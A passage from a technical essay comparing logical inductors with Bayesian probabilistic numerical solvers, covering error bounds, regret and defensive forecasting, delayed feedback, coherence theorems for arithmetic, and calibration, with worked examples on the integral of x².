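If A is provable, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search for a missed deadline finds nothing because f's deadlines are correct. If A is not provable, the first search finds nothing. A logical inductor never approaches certainty in an unprovable sentence, so the price of A eventually stays below 1 − 1/b for some b, and the second search finds a missed deadline. For example, if f gives day 1,000 as the deadline for 99 cents and the price on day 1,001 is 98 cents, A has no proof.

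Exactly one of the searches succeeds, so running both decides whether the axioms prove A. A program that could do this for every sentence of arithmetic could also decide which programs halt, which is impossible, so f cannot exist.

The lack of a computable deadline seems to be a limited objection, because a reasoner who simply waits for proofs has none either. If she had one, she could wait until it passed and conclude that there was no proof. The difficulty comes from requiring a deadline for all provable sentences at once. A program can settle whether the integral of x² exceeds 0.3, so a computable deadline for sentences of that kind would not lead to a contradiction. But the criterion does not provide one, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how an inductor's running time trades off against its speed of convergence.

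### An error bound for solvers

For the integral of x², we can derive a solver's guarantee in a few lines. Take a gap of width h between two neighbouring points, and let m be its midpoint. Integration by parts gives the error of the trapezoid rule in that gap:

true area − estimated area = −∫ (x − m) f′(x) dx.

Add up the gaps and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the integral of a product in terms of the integrals of the squares:

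|error| ≤ √(∫ (x − m)² dx) × √(∫ f′(x)² dx).

Each gap contributes h³/12 to the integral under the first square root. With n equal gaps, the first factor is therefore 1/(n√12), which equals the posterior standard deviation under the Brownian-motion prior with scale s = 1. The second factor is the function's norm, a measure of size defined by this prior. It depends only on the function and is large if the function climbs or falls steeply.

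Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, a survey of probabilistic methods for integration, give the general form. Every Gaussian-process prior has a matching norm, and if the prior mean is zero and the function's norm is finite,

|error| ≤ norm of the function × posterior standard deviation.

Both factors must use the same scale. Doubling s doubles the standard deviation and halves the norm, so the product stays the same.

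The slope of x² is 2x, so its norm at s = 1 is √(4/3), or about 1.155. The bound is therefore 1/(3n), while the actual error is 1/(6n²).

| Gaps (n) | Actual error | Error bound | Smallest norm that fits the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.167 | 1.118 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 1.146 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 1.153 |

Given the norm, a reasoner with two gaps can be certain that the integral lies within 0.167 of her estimate of 0.375. No theorem about logical inductors provides a comparable guarantee. This kind of error bound is pessimistic for x², and increasingly so as n grows, because it must also hold for much rougher functions with the same norm.

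The posterior standard deviation thus describes the spread of a reasoner's beliefs and is also the largest error the estimate can have for any function of norm 1. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) contains the same result for estimates of a function's value at a single point.

These two meanings, however, apply to different functions. A Brownian path, for example, has no slope, so its norm is infinite. As Mahsereci and Karvonen note, under fairly mild conditions a Gaussian-process prior gives probability zero to the set of functions with a finite norm. A reasoner who believed her prior would therefore be certain that the error bound did not apply to her function. She can still use the prior just to produce an estimate and its worst-case error, but she then needs some other reason to think that the norm is finite.

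### How fast the bound shrinks

Smoother functions allow faster rates. Let r be the number of derivatives that the function has, in a suitable sense, and d the number of variables. With a matching prior and evenly spread points, the largest error for functions of a given norm shrinks in proportion to

n^(−r/d).

The Brownian prior corresponds to r = 1 and d = 1, which gives the 1/n in the table. If r = 2, increasing the number of points from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the bound by a factor of 10,000 for a function of one variable, but only by about 22 for a function of three. Random sampling requires far weaker assumptions, and its typical error shrinks by a factor of 10 for the same increase.

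The theory requires r to be greater than d/2, so the rate is always better than that of random sampling, but sometimes only slightly. Hennig and colleagues tested WSABI on an integral over 19 variables from the search for planets. For an integral over that many variables, the theory requires a function with at least ten derivatives. With exactly ten, the same hundredfold increase in points shrinks the bound by a factor of about 11.

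Rounding errors can also prevent a computer from reaching these rates. A general-purpose solver finds its estimate by solving n linear equations. As the points get closer together, the equations become nearly redundant, and small rounding errors can have large effects. The problem is worse for smoother priors, which have the best rates. Mahsereci and Karvonen describe the usual remedy, adding a small number such as 10^-8 to the diagonal of the equations' matrix. This stabilizes the calculation but limits the solver's accuracy.

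### A spike between the points

The error bound is useful only to someone who knows the norm, and function values can never put an upper limit on the norm. They give a lower limit, because the solver's interpolated curve has the smallest norm of any function that passes through the points. In the table above, this lower limit rises quickly towards the true norm of 1.155, but a reasoner who has only the function values can't conclude that the norm is about 1.15.

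A narrow triangular spike added to x², centred at 0.55 with a width of 0.02 and a height of 50, raises the integral by 0.5, from 0.333 to 0.833. A solver with ten equal gaps evaluates the function at 0.5 and 0.6 but nowhere between them, so it misses the spike. It returns the same estimate of 0.335 as before, with the same standard deviation of 0.029 for s = 1. The correct answer is now about 17 standard deviations from that estimate.

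The error bound still holds, but the function's norm is now about 707, so the bound guarantees only that the integral is within about 20 of the estimate. More points would not solve the problem in general, because a narrower and taller spike could fit between them. For priors on smooth functions, a rounded bump has the same effect.

For a given norm, the function that causes the largest error is not a spike but a row of parabolic arches, one for each gap, that are zero at every evaluation point. With ten gaps, arches with a norm of about 17 are enough to change the integral by 0.5. The solver would still return an estimate of zero, because every value it receives is zero.

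With a fixed prior, the solver's standard deviation would not rise even if an evaluation landed on the spike. If the software keeps refitting the scale of the prior, such an evaluation may sharply increase the fitted scale, and with it the standard deviation. Until an evaluation lands there, the solver has no data that reveal the spike.

A reasoner cannot confirm either model's guarantee just by running the model for longer. For a solver, she also needs the norm of the function, or a bound on it, which she may be able to get elsewhere. The formula x², for example, shows that the slope stays between 0 and 2 on this interval, so the norm is at most 2 and, with ten gaps, the error is at most 0.058. For a logical inductor, she needs to know the day on which its good behaviour begins. That day depends on the particular inductor, and no program can compute it for provable sentences in general.

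A solver's error bound requires a stronger assumption than a logical inductor's guarantees do. If a reasoner assumes too small a norm, the solver's answer can be wrong by any amount. A logical inductor's convergence theorems apply to every sentence in its language and require only consistent axioms, whether or not the subject matter is well-behaved. A solver can also be reliable in the long run without an error bound, since the trapezoid rule converges to the right answer for every continuous function. The advantage of the bound is that it uses a fact about the problem to limit the error in the current answer.

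### A rate for a smaller class of rivals

Defenders of the market approach can reply that logical inductors have no convergence rates because they compete with every efficient trader. A forecaster that competes with a fixed list of strategies can have a guarantee that holds after any number of rounds.

Suppose that K strategies each forecast a series of yes-or-no questions, and that the forecaster learns each answer before the next question. Count yes as 1 and no as 0, and let the loss in each round be the distance between the forecast and the answer. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the strategy that turns out to be best. By weighting the strategies according to their records, a forecaster that knows the number of rounds n in advance can keep its average regret to at most

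√(ln K / (2n)).

For 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.019. The guarantee doesn't require random answers or good strategies, and it holds even if an opponent chooses the answers to make the forecaster do badly.

Squared error allows a much better rate. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give a method whose average regret is at most ln K / (2n), or about 0.0003 for the same numbers. The method keeps a running total

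V = the sum over all strategies of exp(2 × (forecaster's loss so far − strategy's loss so far)).

At the start, every term is 1, so V = K. In each round, the forecaster chooses a forecast that keeps V from rising whether the answer is yes or no. After n rounds, V is still at most K, so no single term can exceed K. Taking logarithms shows that the forecaster's total loss is at most (ln K)/2 above that of any of the K strategies.

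For example, suppose two strategies have equal records, and one forecasts 0.2 and the other 0.8. The method forecasts 0.5, and V falls by about 1% whatever the answer is. If the answer is yes, the second strategy's share of V rises to 77%. If both strategies then repeat their forecasts, the method next forecasts about 0.65.

This is defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. *Predictions as statements and decisions* presents it as a game in which a sceptic announces a betting strategy before the forecaster names a probability. The forecaster can then always choose a probability that prevents the sceptic's capital from growing, whatever the outcome. The logical induction algorithm sets its prices against the trading firm in much the same way. When the forecaster faces one yes-or-no question at a time, it can find the right probability by repeatedly halving an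 interval instead of searching through lists of prices.

Each strategy may use the forecaster's current forecast to make its own, as traders use prices. Adding strategies weakens the guarantee only slightly. With a billion strategies instead of a thousand, the regret bound for squared error after 10,000 rounds rises from about 0.0003 to 0.001. But the forecaster must run every strategy in every round, so the computation grows much faster than the regret bound.

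The list can also be infinite. Perdomo and Recht give a method that competes with every linear function of some observed quantities, provided the coefficients and the observations are not too large. If both vectors have length at most 1, the average regret in squared error after n rounds is at most about 10.4/√n. This bound is too weak to be useful after 100 rounds, but it falls to about 0.01 after a million.

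Perdomo and Recht point out that such guarantees imply little. A forecaster with low regret is only about as good as the best strategy on its list, and all the strategies may be bad. In their simplest example, the forecaster aims only to match its average forecast to the average answer, and does so by repeating the previous answer each time. After n rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/n. On the sequence no, yes, no, yes, this method is wrong in every round after the first but still meets its guarantee.

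### When the answers arrive late

These rates assume that each answer arrives before the next forecast. In logical induction, a proof may arrive long after the inductor has had to assign probabilities to many similar sentences. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies how such delays affect regret.

A fixed delay weakens the regret bound only to a limited extent. Suppose every answer arrives within 100 rounds. The forecaster can split the rounds into 100 series, with rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on in the first and rounds 2, 102, 202 and so on in the second, and run a separate copy of the method on each. Within a series, every answer arrives before the next forecast. But each copy learns from only a hundredth of the rounds, so for 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the bound on average regret rises from 0.019 to 0.19.

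If the delays keep growing, low regret can become impossible. The paper's example uses the same growing blocks as the sentences about remote digits of pi, but with coin tosses instead of digits. The forecaster predicts one toss once, a second 10 times, a third 100 times and so on, and learns each result only after its last forecast of that toss. The sensible forecast is again 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 each time. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty has an error of 0 if the toss lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

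After four coins and 1,111 predictions, the sensible forecaster's total loss is about 278. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most 111, even if the first three coins landed tails, so the sensible forecaster's average regret is at least 0.15. With immediate answers and only two strategies to compete with, the upper bound on average regret under squared error would have been about 0.0003.

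Adding more coins doesn't help, because the newest coin always dominates the total. If the list also includes a gambler who always forecasts tails, a forecaster can avoid this problem only by leaning toward the correct outcome on every coin. Average regret therefore cannot go to zero, even though the best forecast is obvious. Comparing the forecaster with only a few strategies does not restore the rate.

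Giving less weight to later predictions, so that each coin counts about equally, solves the problem in this example, but the problem returns if the number of repetitions grows faster still. The algorithm in the paper, EvOp, instead compares two forecasters only on predictions that each made after learning the result of the previous prediction in the comparison. A gambler is then compared on only one prediction per coin, so it cannot recover all its losses with one lucky toss. If some forecaster on the list makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence of the questions, EvOp's predictions there converge to the same values. The paper gives no such guarantee for a forecaster that is good but not optimal.

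The method is slow because each comparison has to wait for the last one to finish. If the delays grow exponentially, the waiting times grow like those of the trader who buys one unproved theorem at a time. In the paper on delays, Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their time bounds "weak" is an understatement. If the questions concern arbitrary programs, some answers never arrive and the bound is infinite.

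The defenders' reply therefore works for questions whose answers arrive fairly soon, such as whether each of a series of computations will finish within an hour. It does not work for remote digits of pi or theorems with very long proofs, which are the cases logical induction was meant to handle.

Regret is a total over many questions, so it guarantees little about any one of them, even when answers arrive immediately. An average regret of 0.019 over 10,000 questions allows a total of 186. The forecaster could therefore be completely wrong about 186 integrals that the best strategy got right, and any given integral could be among them. With squared error the total is about 3.5, which still allows three such mistakes. A solver's error bound, however, applies to the particular integral, provided that someone can supply the norm.

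## Whether beliefs about related quantities fit together

If a reasoner's beliefs are coherent, her estimates for the two halves of an integral add up to her estimate for the whole. A single run of a probabilistic solver meets such requirements exactly, but only for a narrow set of questions. A logical inductor meets them approximately, after an unknown delay, for everything its language can express. No program can meet them exactly for all of arithmetic.

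### A limit on every program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning to use a language rich enough for scientific hypotheses and to assign probabilities that a machine could in some sense compute. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that these two aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic. No program can compute probabilities for every sentence that are coherent with respect to what Peano arithmetic proves.

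Two quick arguments for this result fail. The first is that a coherent reasoner must be certain of the output of every computation that finishes, but a program could meet this requirement by running each computation to the end. The second is that no program can decide which sentences are theorems. But P may give probability 1 to some sentences that are not theorems, so computing P would not necessarily determine which sentences are theorems.

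The proof uses P to build a program that goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, keeping a set S of the sentences accepted so far. For each sentence A, the program computes P(S and A) and P(S and not A) to increasing precision until one of them is clearly above zero, then accepts A or "not A" accordingly. The search always ends because the two probabilities add up to P(S), which is positive. If P(S) is 0.3, for example, one of them is at least 0.15, so computing both to within 0.05 is enough to show that one is above zero.

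This program would eventually accept or reject every sentence. Its choices could never contradict each other or the axioms, because a contradictory set of sentences has probability 0. It would therefore produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, implies that no program can do that.

Settling for one-sided bounds doesn't help. Suppose a program could produce only rising lower bounds that converge to each probability. A lower bound of 0.6 for "not A" is also an upper bound of 0.4 for A, so the bounds for the two sentences would approach P(A) from both sides, and P would be computable after all.

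Some philosophers have asked that probabilities do more than respect proofs. Gaifman's condition, which logical inductors do not satisfy, requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit of the probabilities that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent function satisfying this condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The axioms prove or refute every sentence that a finite calculation can settle, so coherence fixes the probabilities of those sentences. Gaifman's condition then fixes the probability of "some number has this property" from its individual cases, and repeating the argument covers sentences with more and more layers of "some" and "every". Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no program can compute such a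 function, even in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues report an earlier result by Sawin and Demski, who showed in 2013 that one published proposal for combining probability and logic has no computable approximation.

### Computable only in the limit

Without Gaifman's condition, a program can approach a coherent function by producing, for each sentence, an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. One way is to go through the sentences in order and accept each one unless those already accepted refute it. The program can never confirm that no refutation exists, so it accepts sentences provisionally and revises its choices if it later finds one. Each sentence changes status only finitely many times. Giving probability 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the others is coherent, but such a reasoner would have no doubts and could never learn anything. Mercier and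 colleagues therefore average several such functions, each built on different assumptions about what observers will find, which gives some sentences probabilities between 0 and 1.

The paper argues that this result is unsatisfactory for finite beings, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". At any finite step, nobody can know how far the current guess is from its final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Scientists do rely on statistical methods that are exact only for infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, and no comparable rate exists here.

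The complaint applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor, which form a coherent function of this type. On any given day, a program computes a price for every sentence, so by the theorem the prices can't be coherent. The standard algorithm, for example, gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences each day, so infinitely many theorems have a price of 0. The case for a logical inductor has to rest on how its prices behave before the limit.

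### How a market becomes coherent

The proof that the limit is coherent starts by showing that a limit exists. Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 45 cents. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was low and sell it when the price was high. It would never risk more than 40 cents and would gain at least 5 cents on every swing, so it would exploit the market. The price of every sentence must therefore converge.

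If two sentences exclude each other, their settled prices must also sum to the settled price of "one or the other". Suppose A and B exclude each other and their prices settle at 40 and 35 cents, while "A or B" settles at 70. Once the deductive process has output enough to rule out A and B both being true, a trader can sell one share each of A and B for 75 cents in total and buy one share of "A or B" for 70. Its holdings and debts then cancel in every plausible world, and it keeps 5 cents. It can repeat this every day, so prices like these cannot last.

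Coherence in the limit is a weak property on its own, because it allows arbitrary probabilities until a computation finishes, as Hacking's proposal did. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 had this property before logical inductors did. It runs randomly chosen programs and treats the output of each as a list of claims. It accepts a list if it finds no conflict with what it has already accepted, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that the algorithm eventually accepts it.

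In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a stronger condition that also constrains the earlier probabilities. Write Mₙ(A) for the probability that an algorithm M gives to A at step n. The algorithm is inductively coherent if:

- its probability for a contradiction tends to 0;
- Mₙ(Aₙ) converges for every quickly computable sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next;
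- Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1 for all quickly computable sequences in which exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is provably true.

Here "quickly computable" means that a program can write out the nth sentence in a time polynomial in n.

Under the third condition, if every Aₙ is a theorem, the probability of Aₙ must tend to 1, because exactly one of Aₙ, a contradiction and a second copy of the contradiction is true, and the contradictions' probabilities tend to 0. The condition also extends to longer lists. Suppose exactly one of A, B, C and D is true, and let E stand for "C or D". Then the probabilities of A, B and E add up to about 1, as do those of C, D and "not E", and those of E and "not E". Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives A + B + C + D ≈ 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The condition also implies ordinary coherence in the limit, because a program can quickly write out a sequence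 that repeats one sentence forever.

A modified version of Demski's algorithm is inductively coherent. But inductive coherence does not require a probability of 10% for "this distant digit of pi is a 7", because no logical relation between sentences implies that probability.

### Relations that hold before the answers arrive

Logical inductors satisfy these conditions and a more general one, affine coherence, which applies to any sequence of linear relations that a program can list in polynomial time. Examples of such relations are "these two probabilities add up to that one" and "this probability is at least as high as that one". If the nth relation holds in every consistent world, the inductor's prices on day n satisfy it with an error that tends to zero as n grows. This does not require the prices to be close to the sentences' truth values.

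The slow program prg always returns 0, 1 or 2. Suppose that on day n the inductor's prices are 0.5 for "prg(n) = 0", 0.4 for "prg(n) = 1" and 0.3 for "prg(n) = 2", which add up to 1.20. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and eventually owes $1, because exactly one of the sentences is true. The trader therefore gains 20 cents whichever number the program returns.

The trader can't count on that gain immediately. Until the deductive process has output enough about prg(n), some plausible world makes all three sentences true, and in that world the trader owes $3, for a net loss of $1.80. So it waits for one sale to resolve before making the next, like the trader in the proof of provability induction. If the sum of the three prices kept returning to $1.05 or more, the trader would gain at least 5 cents each time, without limit. If the sum kept falling to 95 cents or less, another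 trader could profit by buying all three. The sum must therefore tend to 1, even if the individual prices are still changing.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a more elaborate case in which exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and it is hard to tell which three. A logical inductor learns to give each group prices that add up to about 3. If it then lowers the price of one doubtful-looking sentence, the others have to rise. Similarly, if prg returns 0 whenever a second program returns an error, the inductor learns to price "prg(n) = 0" at least as high as the claim that the second program returns an error. The prices continue to satisfy these relations on later days.

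The same applies to estimates of numbers. Suppose a program lists a series of functions, and on day n we ask the inductor for the expected values of the nth function's integral over the whole interval and over each half. If the axioms prove that the halves add up to the whole, the expected values come to add up too. They may not add up exactly, even if every price is correct, because the inductor computes expected values on a grid. For x² and a grid of hundredths, correct prices give 0.05 and 0.30 for the halves and 0.34 for the whole. This rounding gap is at most one grid step, and the grid becomes finer each day.

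None of this guarantees that an inductor's beliefs fit together on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an inductor that takes more than 17 days to learn how "and" works for two particular sentences. On day 17 it might assign probability 0.12 to "A and B" but only 0.01 to B. The usual formula for the probability of A given B divides the first number by the second, which gives 12. The paper's definition caps such ratios at 1 to avoid this.

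A trader can easily exploit this mistake by selling "A and B" for 12 cents and buying B for 1 cent. The trader makes at least 11 cents in every plausible world without waiting for a proof, because plausible worlds already respect the meaning of "and". A logical inductor can still make this mistake on day 17, because the criterion limits only the total that traders can win over all time.

### Many integrals from one run

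Within a single run, a solver's beliefs about related quantities fit together better than a logical inductor's, even though each solver is used for a single numerical question and nobody has proved an affine coherence theorem for solvers. A solver's posterior is a probability distribution over whole functions. For every function in it, the areas under the two halves add up to the area under the whole, so the posterior means of those areas also add up, exactly and without delay.

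With ten equal gaps and the Brownian-motion prior, the solver's estimates for the integral of x² are 0.0425 for the left half and 0.2925 for the right half, which add up exactly to its estimate of 0.335 for the whole. Its credences about a single integral also fit together, since it never assigns a higher credence to exceeding a higher threshold. After only three evaluations, with s = 1, it assigns 70% credence to the integral exceeding 0.3 and 60% to it exceeding 0.34.

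The solver can also use information about one integral to improve its estimate of another. *Bayesian quadrature and energy minimization for space-filling design* (2018) gives general formulas for the joint distribution of several integrals of one function, each with its own weighting. In our example, suppose the reasoner learns that the left half is exactly 1/24, or about 0.0417. Her estimate for the whole falls from 0.3350 to 0.3342, the same drop as in her estimate for the left half, and the standard deviation for the whole falls from 0.029 to 0.020.

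This does not contradict the theorem of Mercier and colleagues, which does not apply to the solver because it has no beliefs about arithmetic. The solver assigns probabilities to statements about an unknown function f, and "f(x) = x²" is not among its assumptions. If the reasoner is also taken to know the formula, her credences are badly incoherent, because the axioms and the formula together imply that the integral is 1/3.

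The solver's credences also conflict with much simpler consequences of the formula. A square is never negative, but after the solver evaluates x² at 0, 1/2 and 1, its distribution for the value at 0.3 has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.35, which implies a credence of 33% that the value is negative. So the solver's credences are exactly coherent, but only among the questions that its prior covers.

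### Runs that do not share their evaluations

Even that much coherence can disappear if the reasoner runs the solver more than once. Suppose one run covers the whole range with ten gaps, and two other runs each cover one half with two gaps.

| Run | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Whole range, ten gaps | 0.335 |
| Left half, two gaps | 0.047 |
| Right half, two gaps | 0.297 |
| Sum of the two halves | 0.344 |

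The three runs are incoherent together, even though each is coherent by itself. If a ticket for each integral pays that integral's value in dollars, a reasoner who treats her estimates as fair prices will buy the tickets for the two halves for a total of 34.4 cents and sell the ticket for the whole for 33.5 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the integral is, so she is certain to lose almost a cent.

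The simplest repair is to pool the evaluations. Together, the three runs evaluated the function at 13 different points. A single run on all 13 gives 0.0424 for the left half, 0.2924 for the right half and 0.3348 for the whole, so the estimates add up again. All three are also closer to the true values than before. Pooling requires no new evaluations, but it does require storing the old ones and redoing the calculation. That takes little work for the Brownian prior but much more for a general Gaussian-process prior.

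Even if runs pool their values, their credences can conflict when each run fits its own prior. A single run on the five values at 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 gives a fitted scale of s = 0.57. Separate runs on the two halves give 0.28 on the left, where x² is nearly flat, and 0.76 on the right, where it is steep. The estimates are the same, but the standard deviation for the left half is 0.029 in the single run and 0.014 in the separate one, so the reasoner would have two different credences about the same integral.

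### Splitting a calculation and joining it up again

A long calculation often has to run in parts, perhaps on different machines. In *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017) work out when solvers can pass results to one another and still return the distribution that a single solver with all the information would return. They mention models of the heart, which combine several kinds of differential equation, each needing its own approximation.

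They prove that two things are sufficient. Every solver in the chain must be Bayesian, meaning that it conditions its prior exactly. And once we fix the inputs of a solver, its output must be independent, under the prior, of everything else computed earlier. (The paper's name for the second condition is "coherence", which is a narrower use of the word than the one in this section.)

Their example is an integral from 0 to 1 split at 1/2, with one solver for each half and the value at 1/2 shared between them. The second condition holds under the Brownian prior because, given its value at 1/2, a Brownian path's later values are independent of its earlier ones, so values on the right add no information about the left half. The two solvers can therefore run in parallel, and their answers add up to exactly what a single solver would have found.

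Under smoother priors, splitting an integral between solvers can change the total estimate. With the prior that treats the slope as a Brownian motion, a single solver given the values at 0, 1/2 and 1 estimates 0.339, made up of 0.040 for the left half and 0.299 for the right. A separate solver given only the values at 0 and 1/2 estimates 0.047 for the left half, which raises the total to 0.346, about twice as far from the true value of 1/3. Its estimate is higher because it lacks the value at 1, which shows that the function climbs steeply after the midpoint. A smooth function that does this is probably already steep at 1/2, so it must have stayed lower on the way there.

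The remedy, as Cockayne and colleagues state, is to share the slope at the midpoint as well as the value. The slope of x² at 1/2 is 1, and with that extra fact the left solver's estimate becomes exactly 1/24. If the prior is smoother still, the solvers must share higher derivatives too. This is usually practical for a function of one variable, but getting slopes from a program that returns only function values takes extra work.

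Many solvers, including BayesCG, fail the first condition. *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (2019) recommends Bayesian solvers for chained calculations because their combinations can stay Bayesian. It also points out that many problems call for other methods because of the problem's structure, the computation needed for exact conditioning, or the risk that the prior is wrong. If the solvers in a chain aren't Bayesian, the final distribution may not be the posterior for any prior.

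### Joint priors for different functions

So far all the integrals have been of the same function. *Bayesian Quadrature for Multiple Related Integrals* (Xi, Briol and Girolami, 2018) extends the method to several functions that resemble one another. It uses a joint prior over the functions, which includes how strongly their values are correlated. Observing a value of one function then changes the estimates for the others, and the posterior is a joint distribution over all the integrals.

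One test uses a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate and an approximation that takes less. The original jumps from −1 to 2 at the middle of its input range, while the approximation jumps from 0 to 1 at the same place. The solver evaluated the original at five points and the approximation at fifteen. When it treated the functions separately, its estimate of the original's integral was off by 0.41. Two versions of the joint prior reduced the error to 0.09 and 0.04. In another test, each integral gave the light reaching a camera from a virtual object, and five nearby camera angles gave five similar functions. The errors were again smaller when the solver estimated the integrals together.

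A joint prior makes the beliefs coherent, but it includes only the relations that somebody put into it. In the test with the jump, the function that is slower to evaluate is exactly three times the faster one, minus 1. The prior allowed only that the two functions might be correlated, and the solver fitted the strength of the correlation to the data. If its estimates had satisfied the exact relation, the error for the slower function's integral would have been three times the error for the faster one's. The reported error for the faster function's integral is 0.02 under both joint priors, so the other error should have been about 0.06, but it was 0.09 under one prior and 0.04 under the other. A user who knew the relation could have built it into the prior and skipped the slower function, but the solver could not discover it by proof.

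The joint calculation also takes more computation than separate ones. For D functions with N evaluations each, the work grows in proportion to N³D³. With five functions and 100 evaluations of each, that is about 125 million basic steps, compared with 5 million for five separate runs. If all the functions use the same evaluation points and the prior has a suitable form, the work grows only in proportion to N³ + D³, or about 1 million steps here. But with that kind of prior, one rough function among several smooth ones could slow the convergence of all the estimates.

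Xi and colleagues also prove that, under that kind of prior, additional functions reduce the error by at most a constant factor, which depends on how closely the functions are related, and do not improve the rate at which the error shrinks. The benefit is therefore greatest when evaluations are scarce.

These repairs extend a solver's coherence to any linear relation its user knows in advance. They do not cover relations such as "if this program halts, the integral exceeds 0.3", because the prior would have to include programs as well as functions. Logical inductors cover such relations, since a trader needs only a way to list them and a deductive process that eventually confirms them.

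### Whether partial coherence is worth having

Since no program can be fully coherent about arithmetic, a bounded reasoner needs a reason to think partial coherence is better than not trying. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel defended approximate coherence in 2018. The usual arguments for full coherence are that it protects against sure losses and improves accuracy. The program that returns 0, 1 or 2 shows how far each argument also applies to partial coherence.

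The example starts from credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Lowering each by 0.067 gives the nearest coherent credences, measured by squared distance. The table shows this correction, half of it, and a cruder one that lowers only the first credence. Each error is the sum of squared differences between the credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

| Credences in 0, 1 and 2 | Sure loss | Error if prg returns 0 | Error if it returns 1 | Error if it returns 2 |
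|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500, 0.400, 0.300 | 20 cents | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 0.467, 0.367, 0.267 | 10 cents | 0.490 | 0.690 | 0.890 |
| 0.433, 0.333, 0.233 | none | 0.487 | 0.687 | 0.887 |
| 0.300, 0.400, 0.300 | none | 0.740 | 0.540 | 0.740 |

Moving only halfway to the nearest coherent credences still halves the sure loss and gains three quarters of the available accuracy, whichever number the program returns. The crude correction in the last row also removes the sure loss, but it makes the credences much less accurate if the program returns 0. So becoming more coherent is guaranteed to improve accuracy only if the reasoner moves in the right direction.

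The improvements in accuracy are also small. The full correction lowers the error by 0.013, while learning that the program returns 0 would lower it by 0.5. A reasoner with limited resources should therefore not use much of them to make credences consistent if the same effort could settle one of the questions. Finding the nearest coherent credences was easy here because there were only three possible outcomes. With 20 sentences related in complicated ways, there may be about a million combinations of truth values to consider.

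The three runs on the integral of x² show another limitation. Their estimates were 0.335 for the whole and 0.047 and 0.297 for the halves. The smallest correction that makes them add up raises the first to 0.338 and lowers the others to 0.044 and 0.294. The total squared error has to fall, and here it falls by almost half. But the estimate for the whole, which was the best of the three, is now almost three times as far from 1/3. Pooling the 13 evaluations also makes the estimates add up, and it improves all three because it uses function values that the separate runs left out.

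## Whether stated confidence matches actual error

Researchers in both fields describe their methods as calibrated, but they mean different things by it. A logical inductor is calibrated over an endless list of sentences, so about 80% of the sentences to which it assigns a probability near 80% should be true in the long run. A probabilistic numerical solver returns a distribution from each run, and it is calibrated if its 90% intervals would contain the answer for 90% of many problems drawn at random from its own prior. It isn't obvious that either property helps someone with a single integral to estimate, because she has only one problem and it wasn't drawn at random from the solver's prior.

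### Calibration over an endless list

Garrabrant and colleagues call their basic result recurring calibration. Take any list of sentences that a program can write out quickly, each of which the axioms prove or refute. On day n, note the inductor's price for the nth sentence, and keep the sentences whose price fell between, say, 79 and 81 cents. Suppose there are infinitely many of these. If the share of truths among them converges, it converges to a number between 0.79 and 0.81. If the share never settles, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range again and again. (Sentences priced very near the edges of the range count only partly, because traders have to react continuously to prices.)

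Calibration is a weak property because a reasoner can cheat. Suppose she gives 100 claims a credence of 0.8 and only 70 of them are true. She can add 50 claims that she knows to be true and give those a credence of 0.8 as well. Now 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is exactly 80%, although her credences have become less sensible.

A stronger theorem, recurring unbiasedness, rules this out. Give each sentence Aᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to infinity. An efficient program has to compute the weights, and it may use the market's prices as long as it depends on them continuously. Write Tᵢ for 1 if Aᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The bias after n days is

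(sum of wᵢ × (Pᵢ(Aᵢ) − Tᵢ)) / (sum of wᵢ), for i from 1 to n.

The bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0. For the cheat above, a program could give weight 1 to the padding and 0 to everything else, and the bias would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. A logical inductor cannot sustain this bias forever if an efficient program can recognise the padding. Recurring calibration is the special case in which the weights select sentences whose prices fall within a given band.

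### Good credences with a terrible record

Both theorems make an exception for cases where the share of true sentences never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues show why with an example that groups sentences about remote digits of pi into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is either all true or all false, and the sensible price is 50 cents. The first three blocks might turn out false, the fourth true and the fifth false.

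| Day | Sentences priced at 50 cents | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 111 | 0% |
| 222 | 222 | 50% |
| 1,111 | 1,111 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 11,111 | 11,111 | 9% |

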